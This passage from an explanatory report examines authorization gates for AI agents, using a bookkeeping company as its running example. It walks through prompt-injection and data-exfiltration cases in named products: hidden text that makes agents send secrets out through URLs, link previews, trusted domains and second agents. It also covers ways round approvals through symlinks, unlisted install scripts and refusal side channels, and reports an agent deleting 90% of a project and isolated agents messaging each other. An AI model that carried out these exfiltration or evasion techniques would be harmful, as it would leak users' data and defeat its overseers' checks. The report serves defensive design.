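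- Permission to invoke. The action must be allowed to happen now, and this many times. A line in an email shouldn't be able to trigger a second payment, even if every value in that payment is correct.

CXI then ties all three to one action through a record called a manifest, which contains hashes of the action and of the evidence for each kind of authority. It also records whose authority the action uses, the policy version, the state of the system at the time of the check and a number unique to the action. The ledger marks the permission as used for the manifest's hash and returns a lease, which the executor requires before it will act. If anyone changes the account number, the manifest's hash changes and no longer matches the permission. An agent also can't combine a valid account check from one payment with an unused permission from another.

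Santos-Grueiro compared CXI with simpler designs on 20 attacks and six legitimate actions. A design that restricted permissions by field but had no ledger rejected 10 of the attacks. One with a ledger but no check on the fields rejected eight. CXI rejected all 20 and allowed all six legitimate actions. Because he built both the simpler designs and the attacks, the results are little evidence of how CXI compares with rival products, but they show that the field restrictions and the ledger catch different attacks.

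The main test of the manifest used 400 episodes in which agents worked on code repositories:

| Outcome | Episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent completed the task safely | 231 |
| The system couldn't parse the model's output | 73 |
| The proposed effect had no authorization | 61 |
| The action ran with authorization but didn't complete the task | 35 |

No unauthorized value, effect or invocation reached execution in any episode. As an earlier section noted, this count can't reveal a route around the gate. It would also mean little if the models had proposed nothing unauthorized, but a separate test suggests that they do propose such actions. Across 240 actions that models composed freely, Santos-Grueiro counted 45 unauthorized values and 16 unauthorized invocations, none of which ran.

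Safe completions made up 58% of the episodes. The other 42% can't all be counted as false denials, because 73 episodes were parsing failures caused by malformed output and 35 passed the gate but failed the task. The 61 episodes without authorization could be correct refusals or false denials, so the false denial rate can't be calculated from this test.

CXI relies on trusted programs called validators to check which effects are acceptable, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that they catch every harmful one. If a validator accepts a code change that introduces a security hole, the manifest ensures that exactly this change is applied. In a review of 40 tasks that had passed the gate, 11 still needed attention, for reasons such as missing tests or an installation script that someone should inspect. Someone also has to classify every field of every tool. Santos-Grueiro's own policies covered 149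 fields, and a first audit found 18 mistakes, half of them serious.

### Files the approval did not cover

A file's hash covers only that file, but a program may read many others. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, gives the example of a deployment file that starts Terraform, a program that sets up cloud services from descriptions in other files. A reviewer approves the deployment file, and the gate records its hash. Someone then edits one of the descriptions so that the new service can also write to a storage area. The deployment file still has the approved hash, so the check passes, and the run grants a permission that nobody approved. The bookkeeping company would have the same problem if its clerk approved the nightly payment job and the gate hashed the job's code but not the expenses spreadsheet it reads.

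Hossen calls the files that a run's configuration tells it to read its authority set. If A is the authority set and S is the set of files that the approval covers, then:

- the approval is sound if A ⊆ S, so that it covers everything the run reads
- the approval is exact if A = S, so that unrelated edits don't end it

A sound approval has what Hossen calls authority-set integrity. If a tool loads every file in a folder, the approval must cover the list of files as well as their contents, because otherwise someone could add a new file without changing any of the old ones.

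To find out how often this matters, Hossen examined 5,251 commits (recorded sets of changes) in 20 public code repositories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) did not change the approved file. Even without an attacker, checking only the approved file would routinely have let an old approval cover new behaviour. The share is uncertain because three repositories account for 203 of the 296 commits, and excluding the one with the most lowers it to 43.6%. Hossen also chose repositories in which the approved file relies on other files, so the figure doesn't describe repositories in general.

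An approval that covers the whole authority set would need renewing for about one commit in ten. This seems reasonable, because only those commits change something the run reads. In a local copy of one project, Hossen edited one line to lower the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The check on the approved file accepted the edit, but the check on the full authority set rejected it.

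Knowing which files belong in the set is harder. Hossen asked two coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, to name the files for four tasks and compute a hash over them. In 62 runs, the agents computed the hash correctly 61 times and covered every required file 59 times. But in 16 runs on the same Terraform deployment, they chose five different sets, and two of the runs included none of the 42 Terraform files. An approval based on either of those runs would have looked valid. Human auditors also found the job difficult. Of 30 draft sets, they corrected 12 and gave up on seven that they couldn't complete.

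Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the hash itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify, such as the tool's own record of its inputs. A simpler solution is to approve a snapshot of the entire repository and run exactly that snapshot. This covers every file in it, but any later edit ends the approval. A snapshot therefore doesn't suit a standing approval, such as a rule that lets an agent run the same command for weeks.

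### Names that come to mean something else

An approval can also fail because a name no longer refers to the same thing. A file name may be a link to another file, and a program can redirect the link. In an early version of ZTAC, an agent requested permission to read a test certificate through a link, and a reviewer approved the request. The agent then pointed the link at a file of passwords and used the approval, which still matched because the request's text hadn't changed. Commey found a similar flaw with Git, the program that records versions of code. The reviewer approved saving a small correction, and the agent added other content before the save.

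Products on the market have had related flaws. Commey describes a 2026 disclosure about six coding assistants whose approval dialogs named a link inside the project, while the change went to a file in the user's home folder. The person deciding could not tell from the dialog what would change.

ZTAC's remedy, object-bound confinement, identifies the actual file or program a request refers to before deciding on it. The reviewer sees the real file's name. The approval covers that file, the exact request and the agent that made it. It works once and expires after ten minutes. When the agent uses the approval, the broker identifies the real file again and refuses if it has changed. For saving code with Git, the approval also covers the current version and the content waiting to be saved.

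Commey tested ZTAC on 74 attacks. Two succeeded, both by hiding a secret in traffic to a permitted address. ZTAC held 14 for a human reviewer and blocked the other 58. When Commey removed the link between approvals and actual objects but kept the check on the request's text, two more attacks succeeded. That is few of the 74, but only six targeted approvals.

ZTAC can't guarantee that the file it checked is the one it uses if the developer's own editor changes the file at the same moment as the broker. Its approvals for Git also don't cover every branch (a parallel line of versions), so a merge gets weaker protection than a simple save.

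### Approved commands that cause more than they state

These checks confirm that the approved command is the one that runs, but they don't reveal everything it will do. In *Agent Approval Laundering*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study approvals that name a command truthfully but omit some of its effects. They call this approval laundering, although it can happen without dishonesty.

The main example is Vite, an open-source tool for building websites. A coding agent requested approval to install the packages that Vite's own code depends on. The approval record gave the exact command and listed one effect, starting a program. After the approval, the package manager also ran a script that the project had set to run after every installation. The run wrote files to the project folder, an effect that was not in the record.

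This case was harmless, and most developers would expect an installation to write files. But the project's files determine what the script does, so anyone who can change them can make the same approved command do something else. In the bookkeeping company, a clerk could approve installing a PDF reader, and the command could run a script that looks for the bank key.

In a second example, an agent called a documentation tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The record included the tool's name but didn't show that using it contacted a remote server. Knowing that the command was an MCP call wouldn't have helped, since some MCP tools run locally. However, a 123-byte configuration file showed that the tool was remote, and the gate could have read it before deciding whether to allow the call.

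Zhang and colleagues sort effects into six classes: starting a program, changing files, changing environment settings, using the network, using containers and using an MCP tool. They then define an approval as closure-bound if its record covers everything the command could set off. Let *a* be the command, *m* the project files that determine what else runs, and *s* the state of the computer at the start. C(a, m, s) is the set of all runs that could follow. For a run τ, Eff(τ) is the set of effects that occur, and Rep(p) is the set of effects listed in the approval record p. The approval is closure-bound if:

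for every run τ in C(a, m, s), Eff(τ) ⊆ Rep(p).

A run lasts until the command and everything it started have finished, or until one of them makes a new request that goes through the gate separately. The record must list every effect that could occur, even if some don't. One run with an unlisted effect is therefore enough to prove that an approval isn't closure-bound, but a run without one proves little because a later run could still have one. A record that always lists all six classes would meet the definition but give the approver no useful information, so Zhang and colleagues also measure how many of the listed effects occur.

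### Why a better policy cannot fix an incomplete record

Zhang and colleagues prove that cleverer rules at the gate can't solve the problem if they use only the record. If two installations have identical records, such rules must treat them the same, even when one only starts programs and should be allowed while the other also changes files and should be refused.

1. The policy receives the same information in both cases, so it allows each installation with the same probability, x. Under a fixed rule, x is 0 or 1.
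2. To be certain of the right answer for the first installation, the policy needs x = 1.
3. To be certain of the right answer for the second, it needs x = 0.
4. No value of x does both.

If the policy allows such requests 70% of the time, it wrongly refuses the harmless installation in 30% of cases and wrongly allows the harmful one in 70%. Changing that rate reduces one error only by increasing the other. The same argument applies to a language model at the gate, or to a person who looks only at the record.

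The proof is simple, but it applies only if the two records are identical to whoever decides. That leaves the company with three choices: give the gate more information, treat every such request as if it were the more dangerous one, or limit what the command can do once it runs.

### How many effects the records omitted

Zhang and colleagues compared 111 approval records with what the commands did. The records came from small test projects, a control test across several coding agents, and real public projects. The researchers counted the records that omitted at least one effect, first using the record alone, then adding general knowledge of the command (for example, that installing packages usually writes files), and finally adding the project's own configuration files.

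| Source of the records | Records | Omitting an effect, record only | With knowledge of the command | With project files as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test projects | 60 | 30 | 15 | 13 |
| Control test | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real projects | 11 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 111 | 40 | 17 | 13 |

More information clearly helps, and general knowledge of commands accounts for most of the improvement. The overall rate of 40 in 111 doesn't estimate how often approvals omit effects in practice, because it depends on the mix of sources. The control test checked whether differences in recording between products created false omissions, and it found none. Of the 11 runs on real projects, 10 had an incomplete record, but these came from only eight cases, chosen because their commands start other steps. The same omissions appeared in more than one product among Claude Code, GitHub Copilot CLI and Qwen Code,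 so a fault in a single product is an unlikely explanation.

Zhang and colleagues made the comparison after the commands had run, although it used only information available before each one ran. For a stricter test, they froze their prediction program and recorded its predictions for 18 workflows from 18 new repositories before running any of them. One workflow failed during setup, leaving 17.

Predictions from the command alone missed 10 effects across the 17 workflows. Adding the project files reduced this to three. These are counts of individual effects, whereas the table counts records. With the files, predictions matched the full set of effects in 13 workflows, up from nine. On average they included 92.6% of the effects that occurred, up from 77.0%, without a rise in false predictions. All of the improvement came from workflows chosen because they set off extra steps. In the comparison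 group of low-risk workflows, predictions missed two effects with or without the files.

The policy that Zhang and colleagues tried would also have asked for another approval decision in 17 of the 18 workflows. In nine of the 17 that ran, the simpler record already listed every effect that occurred. A company using this policy would interrupt its staff almost every time, and by this measure about half the interruptions would be unnecessary. The company could have the policy ask only about certain effects, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

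In one trial, the predictor was connected to Claude Code's existing permission system, where it flagged a build command and asked for approval. Nobody was there to answer, so the system refused the command and no file changed. The trial shows that predictions can reach the gate before a command runs, but it didn't test whether people make better decisions when they see them.

### What prediction misses

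The six classes of effect are broad. A record that lists "file" covers both writing a temporary file and deleting the supplier register, and "network" doesn't distinguish the package server from a stranger's computer. Zhang and colleagues leave destinations, credentials and severity to finer versions of the scheme. A fraudster could therefore do serious damage that their count would not treat as an omission.

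A predictor can also read only what exists when the gate decides. An installation script may download more code while it runs, a remote server may change its behavior after approval, and some scripts do different things depending on the date or the computer. Reading the project files will catch some of this, but no program can work out every effect of every possible script, for the same reason as in the 1976 theorem on permissions.

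The test was also small, with only 17 workflows, and it didn't measure changes to environment settings, so the predictions may have missed more effects than the three Zhang and colleagues observed. They warn that an incomplete prediction can give false assurance, since a person who sees a detailed list of effects may assume it is complete.

### Using a sandbox to enforce the approved effects

A company can enforce the prediction as a limit, so that a mistake in it causes a false denial instead of a theft. If the record lists only starting programs and changing files in one folder, the sandbox can permit those effects and block everything else. If the PDF reader's script also tries to open the settings file that holds the bank key, the operating system blocks it, and the installation may fail. The agent can then submit a new proposal that includes the extra effect, and the clerk can ask why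 a PDF reader needs it.

Zhang and colleagues recommend this arrangement but didn't test it. ZTAC provides the nearest evidence, although its sandbox enforces a general policy rather than a prediction for each command. Commey generates the sandbox's rules from the same policy that the broker uses, which avoids the kind of mismatch that caused false denials in Jing's system. If the broker would ask a person about an action, the sandbox deliberately refuses it, because a program that is already running has no way to ask for approval.

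When Commey removed the detailed rules and let programs use everything in the project folder, seven more of the 74 attacks succeeded. A sandbox that only confines a program to a folder doesn't protect the sensitive files in that folder.

ZTAC also forbids the programs it launches from starting other programs, which blocks one of the main ways a command expands beyond what was approved. But ordinary software routinely starts other programs. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations but only four of seven longer workflows. One workflow failed because building software required starting a second program, and another because it needed a separate Python environment with protected files. Speed was a smaller problem. A short Python program took 26.4 milliseconds instead of 8.0.

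A sandbox can't stop a harmful effect that falls within the approved limits. An installation usually needs the network to fetch packages, and a package's script can use the same connection to send data out. The company can reduce this risk by downloading the packages first and running their scripts later without a network connection. Even then, a script can leave a file in the project folder that another program later runs outside the sandbox.

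## Indirect action and information leaks through permitted steps

An agent acts indirectly when it brings about an effect through a step it has permission to take. For example, it may leave a file in a folder, where the file does no harm until another program runs it. Opening a web page, saving a note for next week or sending a message to another agent can also look harmless at the gate and still lead to a payment or a leak.

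### What counts as an action

Many gates sort tools by whether they change anything. *KAIJU*, for instance, sets its lowest limit for routine scheduled tasks, but its scoring still lets a read-only query pass in them unless the tool's author gave dangerous arguments a higher score.

A better test is whether a step can contribute to a protected effect, immediately or later, directly or through something that reacts to it. Disclosing information is also an effect, so a step can be an action even if it changes nothing inside the company. The test has to start from a list of protected effects because almost every step contributes to something, and a gate that treated every page view as a possible payment would stop all work.

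### A web request that carries data out

To fetch a web page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use hidden text to get an agent to open an address on the attacker's site with private data added to the end. The attacker then reads the data in the server's log. The user may not notice, because the request can happen while the agent loads an image or previews a link.

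At the bookkeeping company, an email could get the agent to open a web address that contains the paper supplier's account number. Opening it discloses the number to whoever runs the site, but a gate that checks only "write" tools misses this because opening a page counts as reading.

Data can still leak when an agent may only contact a list of trusted sites. OpenAI points out that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Other trusted sites store what they receive. The software developer Simon Willison describes several cases on his blog, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. In one, the email assistant Superhuman could load images from a Google domain, and Google Forms on that domain stores data that arrives in an ordinary page request. One email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. In another,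 Salesforce's list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers registered it and received details of sales leads.

In Anthropic's Claude Cowork, the list of permitted services included Anthropic's own, which can store files. Researchers built an attack that gave the agent the attacker's key for that service and had the agent use it to upload the user's files. Keeping the company's keys away from the agent doesn't prevent this attack.

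OpenAI checks the exact address instead of the site. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations, records addresses that are public on the web. The agent may load those automatically, since an address that exists independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain a secret from it. For any other address, the agent has to find another page or the user has to accept a warning. The agent therefore can't automatically load new or private pages, such as a supplier's invoice portal, which a public crawler won't have recorded. Frequent warnings can also train people to click through without thinking, as OpenAI says of strict site lists. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that attacks have become more complex but the problem isn't solved.

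According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude can't construct web addresses and may fetch only those that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned. Anthropic warns that some risk of leaks remains and suggests disabling the tool where this is a concern. Willison (2026) reports that Ayush Paul found a way to leak data despite this rule in the Claude chat app. When a page offers many links, the agent's choice among them can reveal information to whoever runs the site. Paul got Claude to follow a series of links that revealed a user's name, home city and employer, although Claude never wrote an address itself. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links in fetched pages, which also removed an ordinary way of browsing.

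An agent may not need a web tool to leak information. Chat programs such as Slack fetch the links in a message to show a title and a picture, as Willison (2024) explains, so an agent that only posts a message can leak whatever it put in the link. PromptArmor, a security company, notes that nobody has to click the link. A program that posts to Slack can turn these previews off for its own messages, but readers then lose the title and picture.

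### A file that another program runs later

Suppose the bookkeeping agent is allowed to save reports in a shared folder, and a company computer runs every script in that folder at midnight. If the agent saves a script there, it will run with the midnight job's permissions. The gate doesn't catch this because saving a file in that folder is permitted, and the agent has finished work by the time the script runs. The spreadsheet route worked the same way, but a script can do much more than add a payment.

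A person can also set off the delayed effect. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents email the user's own inbox without approval, according to Willison, and these emails could contain images hosted elsewhere. When the user opened one, the mail program requested the image, and that request could send data to an attacker, including links for downloading the user's files.

The company can check a file again before anything uses it. The midnight job could refuse scripts from the agent, or run them in a sandbox with only the agent's permissions. The company could also bar the agent from every folder whose contents other programs run or read as settings. These restrictions would hardly hinder a bookkeeping agent, but they would interfere with a coding agent, whose job is to write files that other programs run.

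Labels that travel with data are another remedy. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes a monitor, ARM, that ranks sources in five levels. From least to most trusted, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, the user's messages and the operator's instructions. Anything derived from several sources gets the lowest of their levels. In one test scenario, an email asks for a $50,000 wire transfer. The agent has a formatting tool summarize the email, then tries to send the summary to the finance department. A simpler check accepts the summary because it came from a permitted tool, but ARM traces it back to the email and blocks the message.

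ARM's default threshold would be a problem for bookkeeping, where most payments start with an email from outside. Because the email is untrusted, ARM would block the payment that depends on it. A trusted program would have to verify the invoice and raise its trust level, and Chinaei leaves open how to design that step safely.

### A note that steers a later session

Some agents save notes for later sessions. A fraudster's email could get the bookkeeping agent to save a false note that someone confirmed the paper supplier's new account by phone. A week later, the agent reads the note while preparing a payment and proposes paying the new account, in a session that contains no suspicious email. A gate that looks for "write" tools may ignore this note because saving it changes only the agent's memory.

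A gate that compares accounts with the register would still refuse the payment. The note does more damage if the gate relies on something the agent reports, such as a field recording whether anyone phoned the supplier.

The company could start every session without notes, but the agent would then have to relearn each supplier's habits. Alternatively, the company could store the source and date with each note and never accept a note as confirmation, so a person would have to record real confirmations elsewhere. Labels like ARM's would help only if they outlast the session. Chinaei defines ARM's record of sources for a single session, so the memory tool would have to save the email's low trust level along with the note.

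### A message to an agent with wider powers

An agent that lacks a permission can ask another agent that has it to act. For example, the bookkeeping agent could ask the company's travel agent to make a payment. A gate that checks only "write" tools treats this message as conversation, even though it can lead to a payment.

For example, in a demonstration of Google's coding tool Antigravity that Willison described in November 2025, hidden text on a web page told the agent to collect code and credentials. The agent couldn't open the file that held the credentials with its file-reading tools, so it used a shell command instead. Following the hidden instructions, it then used a second agent, which controlled a browser, to visit a web address containing the stolen data.

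One remedy is to hold a delegated request to the limits of the agent that started it. Chinaei suggests tokens that travel with a task and can lose permissions at each handover but never gain any, though the work on multiple agents is still to come. The travel agent could then pay on the bookkeeping agent's behalf only what the bookkeeping agent could have paid itself. But companies often set up a more powerful agent so that others can ask for its help. Those requests would have to go to the gate as new proposals, which takes longer and requires a record of who asked for what.

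Agents may also communicate through channels that nobody gave them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files during the July 2026 Hugging Face incident.

### Three payments that exceed the daily budget

A gate can approve every step correctly and still allow a result that the company forbids. For example, an agent might read the supplier register, summarize it, save the summary in a folder, create a link to the folder and email the link to a supplier. The company may permit each of these steps, but together they disclose information from the register.

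The problem is easy to calculate with payments. Suppose the company keeps its ceiling of 5,000 euros per payment and adds a daily budget of 10,000 euros, and three genuine invoices arrive on the same day.

| Payment | Total for the day if paid | Gate that checks only the ceiling | Gate that also keeps a total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 euros | 4,800 euros | allow | allow |
| 3,100 euros | 7,900 euros | allow | allow |
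| 2,600 euros | 10,500 euros | allow | refuse |

If *s* is the sum already approved that day and *p* is the new payment, the second gate allows the payment only if:

p ≤ 5,000 and s + p ≤ 10,000.

The total must include payments that the gate has approved but the bank hasn't yet made. Otherwise, the gate could check three requests in quick succession against a total of zero each time. A limit on the previous 24 hours is safer than one that resets at midnight, which would let an agent spend 10,000 euros just before midnight and another 10,000 just after. The drawback of the rule is that a genuine invoice has to wait. Which invoice waits depends on the order of the requests, since the gate would have refused the 4,800-euro payment if it had come last.

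*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such rules as automata, simple machines with a current state and a list of permitted moves. In the budget rule, the state is the running total. Schneider's example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The program starts in a state where it may send. Reading a file moves it to a state where it may not, so the monitor stops the program if it tries to send.

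### A 24-run pilot of history-aware authorization

A small pilot compared gates that took account of earlier events with gates that did not. One low-cost model used mock email, remote login, code hosting and payment services. The developer prepared four attacks and four similar but legitimate tasks, then ran all eight under three policies. The history-aware gate evaluated what would become true if a step succeeded, given everything that had already happened.

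| Policy | Attacks that reached the forbidden result, of 4 | Legitimate tasks completed, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4 | 4 |
| Gate that judges each step separately | 3 | 4 |
| History-aware gate | 0 | 4 |

The gate that judged each step separately didn't block any of the attacks. The model abandoned the fourth attack on its own, and the developer didn't count this as a success for the gate.

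The pilot shows that a gate that keeps a history can catch combinations of actions that separate checks allow, but four attacks are too few to establish a failure rate. A gate that missed one attack in three, independently each time, would still stop all four about a fifth of the time. The same developer designed the history-aware gate and the attacks, so the gate may have recorded exactly the facts these attacks depended on. A gate that records payments but not shared links, for example, can enforce the budget but miss a leak of the supplier register.

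### Lampson's confinement problem

Some leaks don't require any tool meant for communication. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. The operating system can keep the program out of the customer's other files, but the program still has the data it needs. The confinement problem is to prevent it from passing that data to anyone except the customer. Lampson notes that a leak, unlike a wrong result, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

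He sorts the ways out into three groups:

- Storage channels use something that the program can change and an outsider can read. The program may write a file for its owner. It can also open and close a file so that the owner, by testing whether the file is in use, receives one bit at a time.
- Legitimate channels carry information for a proper purpose. A program's owner needs a copy of the bill, for example, and the program can encode data in the amount.
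- Covert channels are not intended for information at all. The program can vary how hard it works the computer, and another program can measure the slowdown.

A side channel is any way for information to pass through behavior not meant to carry it, so the file locks, the coded bill and the slowdown are all examples.

Lampson first requires that a confined program keep no memory between runs, which would rule out an agent's saved notes. Any program that the confined program calls must also be either trusted or confined. In Antigravity, this would put the browser agent under the same limits as the agent that directs it. For legitimate and covert channels, he proposes masking, in which the customer determines what goes into the channel. For example, if the customer can calculate the bill in advance, the program can't vary the amount to leak information.

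Masking also works for payments. Suppose the paper supplier wants to know what the company pays a competitor. The bookkeeping agent could encode the answer in the cents of its next payment. Two digits can express 100 values, and both 4,800.00 and 4,800.37 euros are under the ceiling. If the payment program takes the amount from the approved invoice, the agent can no longer choose the cents, but it may still choose when to pay, and the timing can also carry information.

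Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Where blocking a channel is impractical, he suggested limiting how much information it can carry.

### How much 20 answers can reveal

There are at most 2ⁿ possible sequences of *n* yes-or-no answers, so the recipient can use them to distinguish at most 2ⁿ cases. Information in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of equally likely cases, so 20 answers can reveal at most log₂(2²⁰) = 20 bits.

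Suppose the company has a secret maximum price for a building, a whole number of euros from 1 to 1,000,000. A gate tells the agent whether a possible bid is within the limit. The agent asks about 500,000 euros, then keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range. Twenty questions are enough to find the exact price, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, prices. But 20 such answers about a random 128-bit key would still leave at least 2¹⁰⁸ possible keys on average.

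This limit holds only if the answers carry no other information. If a refusal comes with one of seven reasons, each answer has eight possible forms and can carry three bits, so 20 answers can reveal 60 bits. Differences in response time could add more. A choice among 26 links can likewise carry up to 4.7 bits, so ten choices can spell a ten-letter name.

A few bits can do serious harm, since whether a company is about to be sold takes only one.

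### Why a monitor of one run cannot enforce an information-flow rule

Schneider proved that a monitor that checks every step an agent takes can't exactly enforce the rule that no information flows from a secret to an outsider. His result covers reference monitors, firewalls and other mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule.

A monitor of this kind has only the current run to judge. Let Π be the set of all runs an agent could produce. The monitor can enforce a policy P only if there is a test p for single runs such that:

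P(Π) is true exactly when p(r) is true for every run r in Π.

A daily budget has this form, because each day's payments either exceed it or don't. A rule that messages must reveal nothing about a competitor's price lacks it, because whether a message reveals the price depends on what the agent would have written if the price had been different.

Consider three agents that tell the paper supplier when to expect payment:

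| Agent | Message if the competitor's price is high | Message if it is low | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friday | Friday | none |
| B | Monday | Monday | none |
| C | Friday | Monday | one bit |

Agents A and B are harmless, so the monitor has to allow their runs. But every run of agent C looks identical to a run of A or B, even to a monitor that knows the price, so the monitor has to allow both of C's messages too. A supplier who knows C's pattern then learns whether the price is high. A longer history doesn't solve this, because it still doesn't show what C would have done at a different price.

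A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that the agent may send nothing after reading the price, so the price can't leak through its messages. Schneider points out that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, and this one would stop the bookkeeping agent from writing to any supplier after it had opened the register.

His result doesn't cover tools that analyze a program's possible runs before it starts. Such analysis is difficult for language models, and Chinaei considers it impractical to track these indirect flows fully because the model's reasoning is opaque.

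### Leakage through refusals

A gate can create a side channel even when it works correctly. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes covert channels as typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly, and a gate's refusal fits that description.

In Chinaei's example, hidden text tells an agent to read a protected file. The monitor refuses with "permission denied" instead of "file not found", so the agent can infer that the file exists. It then emails this fact to the attacker. The email contains nothing from the file, so a check that follows data from tool to tool finds no connection. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. An agent can also try many files and report the pattern of refusals, or disguise the result by using a calculator to turn it into a number.

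To catch such leaks, ARM records each refusal and links it to the next tool call. It blocks any call that traces back to an earlier refusal through a chain of these links. Nobody can observe whether the refusal influenced the agent, so ARM assumes it did.

Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios: the email about the protected file, the wire-transfer summary, and a contact record with a trusted name but an attacker's email address. ARM blocked all three, and each check took less than a millisecond. A simpler monitor, which only checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session, blocked none. Chinaei built each scenario around a feature that the simpler monitor lacked, so this result was close to guaranteed. ARM has no measured false-denial rate and has not had a large test with current models.

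False denials could be a serious problem. Suppose the bookkeeping agent proposes a payment of 5,200 euros, is refused, and properly calls a tool that asks a person for help. ARM would block that call as a possible leak. Read literally, the published algorithm then records the blocked call as a new refusal and links it to the next call, so a single refusal could stop the rest of the session. That reading is hard to reconcile with Chinaei's acknowledgment that ARM can miss leaks spread over several later steps. Applying the rule only to calls that send information outside would let the agent ask for help, but it would still block some honest messages.

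### Whether to tell the agent the reason

KAIJU hides the reason for a refusal. When its gate blocks a tool, the model receives a generic error and can't distinguish a blocked tool from a broken one. *KAIJU* contrasts this with Progent, which returns a message that could help the agent adjust its next attempt.

The claim in *KAIJU* that this leaves "no adaptive attack surface" is too strong. Failed steps are still visible to the model, and if a tool rarely breaks, a failure usually means the gate refused the step. After a failure, KAIJU also has a language model repair the plan, possibly by changing the arguments or choosing another tool. An agent under an attacker's influence could therefore keep testing the gate without seeing an explanation. The published tests measured speed and task performance, not leakage.

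Developers need the gate's reasons for a refusal to find out why a legitimate payment failed. An honest agent that learns 5,200 euros exceeds the ceiling can ask a person to approve the payment, but a hijacked agent could split it in two to stay under the ceiling. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a compromise for requests that would send information from a conversation to a third party. The system either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way.

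A company can write the full reason for a refusal to a log that developers can read and the agent can't. It can also give the agent any reason that doesn't depend on confidential information, such as that an amount isn't a number. For a protected file, the gate can return the same answer whether or not the file exists. Many rules don't need secrecy. ScopeGate gave its attacker a reason after every refusal and still refused all 29 unauthorized attempts.

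The company can also limit the number of refusals, following Lampson's advice to bound what a channel can carry. If the gate gives only yes-or-no answers and ends the session at the third refusal, 20 requests can produce 1,351 different patterns of answers, or about 10.4 bits instead of the 20 bits possible without the limit. The drawback is that an agent that makes three honest mistakes has to wait for a person to restart it.

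## Who decides at the gate: rules, people or another model

Fixed rules, a person or another AI model can make the gate's decisions. Suppose the bookkeeping agent asks to pay the paper supplier's $8,400 into a new account. A rule can detect that the account isn't in the register, but it can't determine whether the supplier has changed banks. The clerk can find out with a phone call if she reads the request closely enough to notice the new account. A model can compare the email with years of earlier correspondence in seconds, but a fraudster may have written part of what it reads.

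| Approver | What it can judge | How it errs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Whatever the company can state in advance, such as which accounts it may pay | They pass a bad request that fits every rule and refuse a good one that doesn't | Writing the rules and keeping them current |
| A person | Whether the action makes sense for the business, using knowledge from outside the system | Approves out of habit after many requests | Attention, and delay for the agent |
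| Another model | Whether the action seems to fit what the user asked for | Accepts misleading text, or takes a vague request for permission | A model call for each request it checks |

### Where fixed rules work and fail

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) compares a rule with a model's judgment. The rule lets an agent read anything in its project folder, and a program can check that instantly. The model has to decide whether reading the computer's password file is relevant to fixing a web app. The answer depends on the user's setup and tolerance for risk, which the model hasn't been told.

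Rules fail when they cover the wrong thing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 77 of them, shell commands got around rules that applied only to the agent's built-in file tools. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command instead of its effect.

Rules can also fail by being too strict, because people then switch them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so these reports show how rules fail but not how often.

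Someone also has to write the rules. Wang and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a system that uses a language model to draft them and that missed nearly 30% of the rules it needed. Even with a complete set, the bookkeeping company can't tell from the rules that an invoice from a registered supplier is for paper that never arrived.

### Anthropic's test of people against a classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares people with a classifier, here a model that decides which requested actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

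Each of the 1,053 testers saw one dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. It does report how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
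| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could have blocked a command, they would have stopped 943 between them, only six more than the classifier alone.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop examining each one.

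Anthropic was testing its own product and used the results to justify making that product the default. The testers had no work of their own at risk, so developers on real projects may catch more than 13.6%. The classifier's 89% is also hard to judge without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic doesn't give for this experiment, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, these objections are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

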